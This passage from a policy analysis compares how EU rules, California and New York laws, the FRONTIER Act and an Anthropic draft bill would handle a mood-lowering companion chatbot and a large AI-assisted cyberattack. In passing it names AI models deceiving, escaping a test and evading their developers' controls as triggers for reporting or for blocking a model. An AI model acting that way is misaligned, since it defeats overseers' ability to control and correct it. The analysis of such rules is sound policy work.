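The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market. That effect can come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale, but it need not come from a single incident. The definition mixes the two kinds of hazard, because reach is a feature of cumulative hazards and capability is a feature of threshold hazards.

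The EU law's triggers also mix the two kinds of hazard. Its training compute threshold of 10^25 operations, a proxy for capability, is a tenth of the American one, so it would cover many efficient models that the state laws miss. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model based on other criteria, including capability test scores and the number of registered users. It presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

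The voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, makes the duties more specific, and developers can use it to show that they comply. Developers that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The first three are the usual AI threshold hazards. Harmful manipulation (distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers) could happen in one campaign or accumulate over many conversations.

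Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to public mental health and to democratic processes. Under the Code, the features that can make a risk systemic include dependence on reach and compounding effects. A developer could therefore treat the slight drop in mood among the ten million users as a systemic risk. But the developer makes that decision itself, at least at first, and could argue that the drop has nothing to do with high-impact capabilities.

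The European rules are clearer than SB 53 about the gang's attack. The Code's definition of cyber offence includes making large attacks easier for malicious people, regardless of who approved each step. Developers must assess the risk before release and keep reducing it afterwards. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model, but they don't need permission to release one.

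A separate part of the AI Act bans systems that use deliberately manipulative techniques, or exploit people's age or disability, in ways likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble includes "harms that may be accumulated over time" among these harms, which is the most direct recognition of cumulative harm in any of these laws. The ban would probably still miss the chatbot, because the harm to each user is slight and the company isn't trying to manipulate anyone.

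The EU's Digital Services Act is closer to the kind of regulation cumulative hazards call for. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, must assess their systemic risks every year, reduce them and pay for an independent audit. The risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, so a platform can't dismiss an effect just because it is small for each person. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

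The chatbot has ten million users, so this law's strictest duties wouldn't apply to it. Five such chatbots would together have more users than the law's limit, but each would still be below it. It is also unclear whether a chatbot counts as a platform or a search engine, since it writes its answers instead of showing people what others have posted. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, far above the limit that would apply if the Commission treats it as a search engine. The classification is clearer when a company builds a chatbot into an existing platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding its chatbot Grok.

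### Rules for companion chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, addresses everyday harm from companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must have a procedure for handling talk of suicide, and must refer users who raise it to crisis services. When they know a user is a child, they must also remind the child to take a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images.

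Anyone injured by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, which gives people a reason to sue even when their losses are small. But users of the invented chatbot could sue only if the company broke one of the listed rules, so a company that follows them all may keep lowering its users' moods.

The break reminder shows how poorly SB 243 fits a harm that builds up. The people who grew attached to warm chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' experiment talked to them for only five to ten minutes a day, so none would have reached the three-hour reminder. An earlier version of the bill would have come closer to addressing the cause by restricting features that encourage compulsive use, such as rewards at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that provision.

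New York has had a similar law since November 2025, with reminders for adults as well as children and fines of up to $15,000 a day. California's legislature also passed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, but Newsom vetoed it in October 2025 as too broad. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found the same pattern across the country, with lawmakers whose wide-ranging bills had failed returning with narrower ones, including rules on how chatbots treat children. Narrow bills are easier to pass and enforce, but they leave out small effects on adults, who make up most of the invented chatbot's users.

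### Blocking a model under the FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-CA) and Lori Trahan (D-MA) and four colleagues introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Its definition of catastrophic risk follows the states' definitions, including the words "single incident". But its clause on weapons also covers help with a cyber weapon that isn't publicly available (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), so the bill would cover the gang's attack even if people directed it.

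*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that developers would also have to report more, including stolen model files, loss of control and deception, even if no one had been hurt. They would probably have to report a model that broke out of a test. The government could learn about many small events this way, but it could stop a model only over a very large one.

To do that, the Commerce Secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day.

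The bill defines the phrase as a present or impending catastrophic *risk*, so a court could accept that the risk is present as soon as tests show that a model can do the damage. The government might then not have to wait until an attack was about to happen, as the word "imminent" suggests. That reading suits a threshold hazard, because a stricter one would leave the government too little time. The expiry dates suit such a hazard less well, because a model doesn't lose a dangerous ability after 90 days. The Secretary would have to make the case again every 90 days or so until the developer or the model's potential victims had better defences.

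The July bill has other weak points. The outside verifiers who assess the largest developers would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. By that standard, a model with a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster passes if its benefits are worth more than $10 billion. This applies the reasoning behind a tax to a threshold hazard. The official in charge could also raise the 10^26 cutoff but not lower it, even as training becomes more efficient.

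Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte, who is not a formal sponsor of the new version. Hashim and colleagues describe it as the least prescriptive of the three main bills in Congress, with no binding federal safety standards, though it would give the government power to block dangerous models. The July version would have overridden the three states' frontier laws, but the new one leaves stronger state laws in place.

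### Anthropic's draft

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it threatened at least $1 billion in damage or about 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would report such a danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would have to persuade a federal judge before blocking the model. No other federal agency could suspend it.

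Hashim collects the main criticisms. The evaluators could certify themselves, so they would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. In the earlier example of a model worth $3 billion to its maker and carrying $10 billion of expected harm, the draft would require the judge to consider the $3 billion but not the $10 billion.

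Anthropic's spokesperson defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies" that the company had been advocating since June. Its head of federal affairs conceded that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to revise it. The case for involving a judge is also stronger than critics allow, because the administration had restricted Anthropic's own models a few months earlier without a statute behind it, and a court would stop officials from punishing a company they disliked. The July FRONTIER Act offers much of that protection by giving the developer a quick hearing after the government acts, which is the better order when the danger is irreversible.

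Both the July FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override state laws on catastrophic risk but keep state laws that protect children. If either became law, the federal government would regulate most threshold hazards. The states would be left to regulate everyday harms, on which their laws are so far much weaker.

### The two cases under each law and bill

| Law or bill | Chatbot that lowers the mood of ten million users | $1.2 billion cyberattack | When the law acts on the attack | Strongest response to the attack |
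|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, RAISE Act and SB 315 | No | Only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight | Publication before release; a report within 15 days or 72 hours | A fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations outside California |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Possibly, as a risk to public mental health | Yes | Before release and for as long as the model is on the market | An order to withdraw the model; fines of up to 3% of turnover |
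| Digital Services Act | No, because it has fewer than 45 million users | Not aimed at it | – | – |
| SB 243 | Only if the operator breaks a rule on disclosure, suicide or children | No | – | – |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | No | Yes | As soon as the Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | An order to suspend the model; $10 million a day for ignoring it |
| Anthropic's draft | No | Yes | After a federal judge agrees | A court order blocking the model |

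Ordinary consumer-protection and product-liability law also applies to both cases, but a user of the chatbot would have to prove that it caused her low mood.

### Where the gaps are

A long run of medium-sized attacks could fall outside all the American laws on catastrophic risk. If criminals used one model for 400 separate attacks that each caused $5 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come near the laws' damage threshold. A court might treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, but probably not 400 attacks by unconnected gangs. The laws' definition of catastrophic risk therefore leaves out attacks much like those that Britain's cybersecurity agency says are increasing.

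The state laws also depend on the 10^26 line, which most of the Claude models of 2026 fell below. The laws count later training as well as the first stage, but they still don't cover a model if its total is below the line. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definition of a frontier model. Only the legislature can act on its advice, because lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's scope from the bill before passing it.

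No American statute aimed at frontier AI yet lets the government stop a release. The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would give it that power, and California's speed-limit bill would slow the research that leads to dangerous models. None of these would address the chatbot. No law or bill described here would tax a cumulative harm from AI or cap its total amount.

Governments are not collecting the evidence they would need to do so either. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI's risks so that lawmakers can write better rules later. But the law requires developers to produce evidence only about catastrophic risks, as it defines them. From July 2027, SB 243 will add yearly figures on referrals to crisis services, but these will reveal little about milder effects on other users. Neither law requires a company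 to tell anyone if its own data show that its chatbot makes users slightly unhappier.
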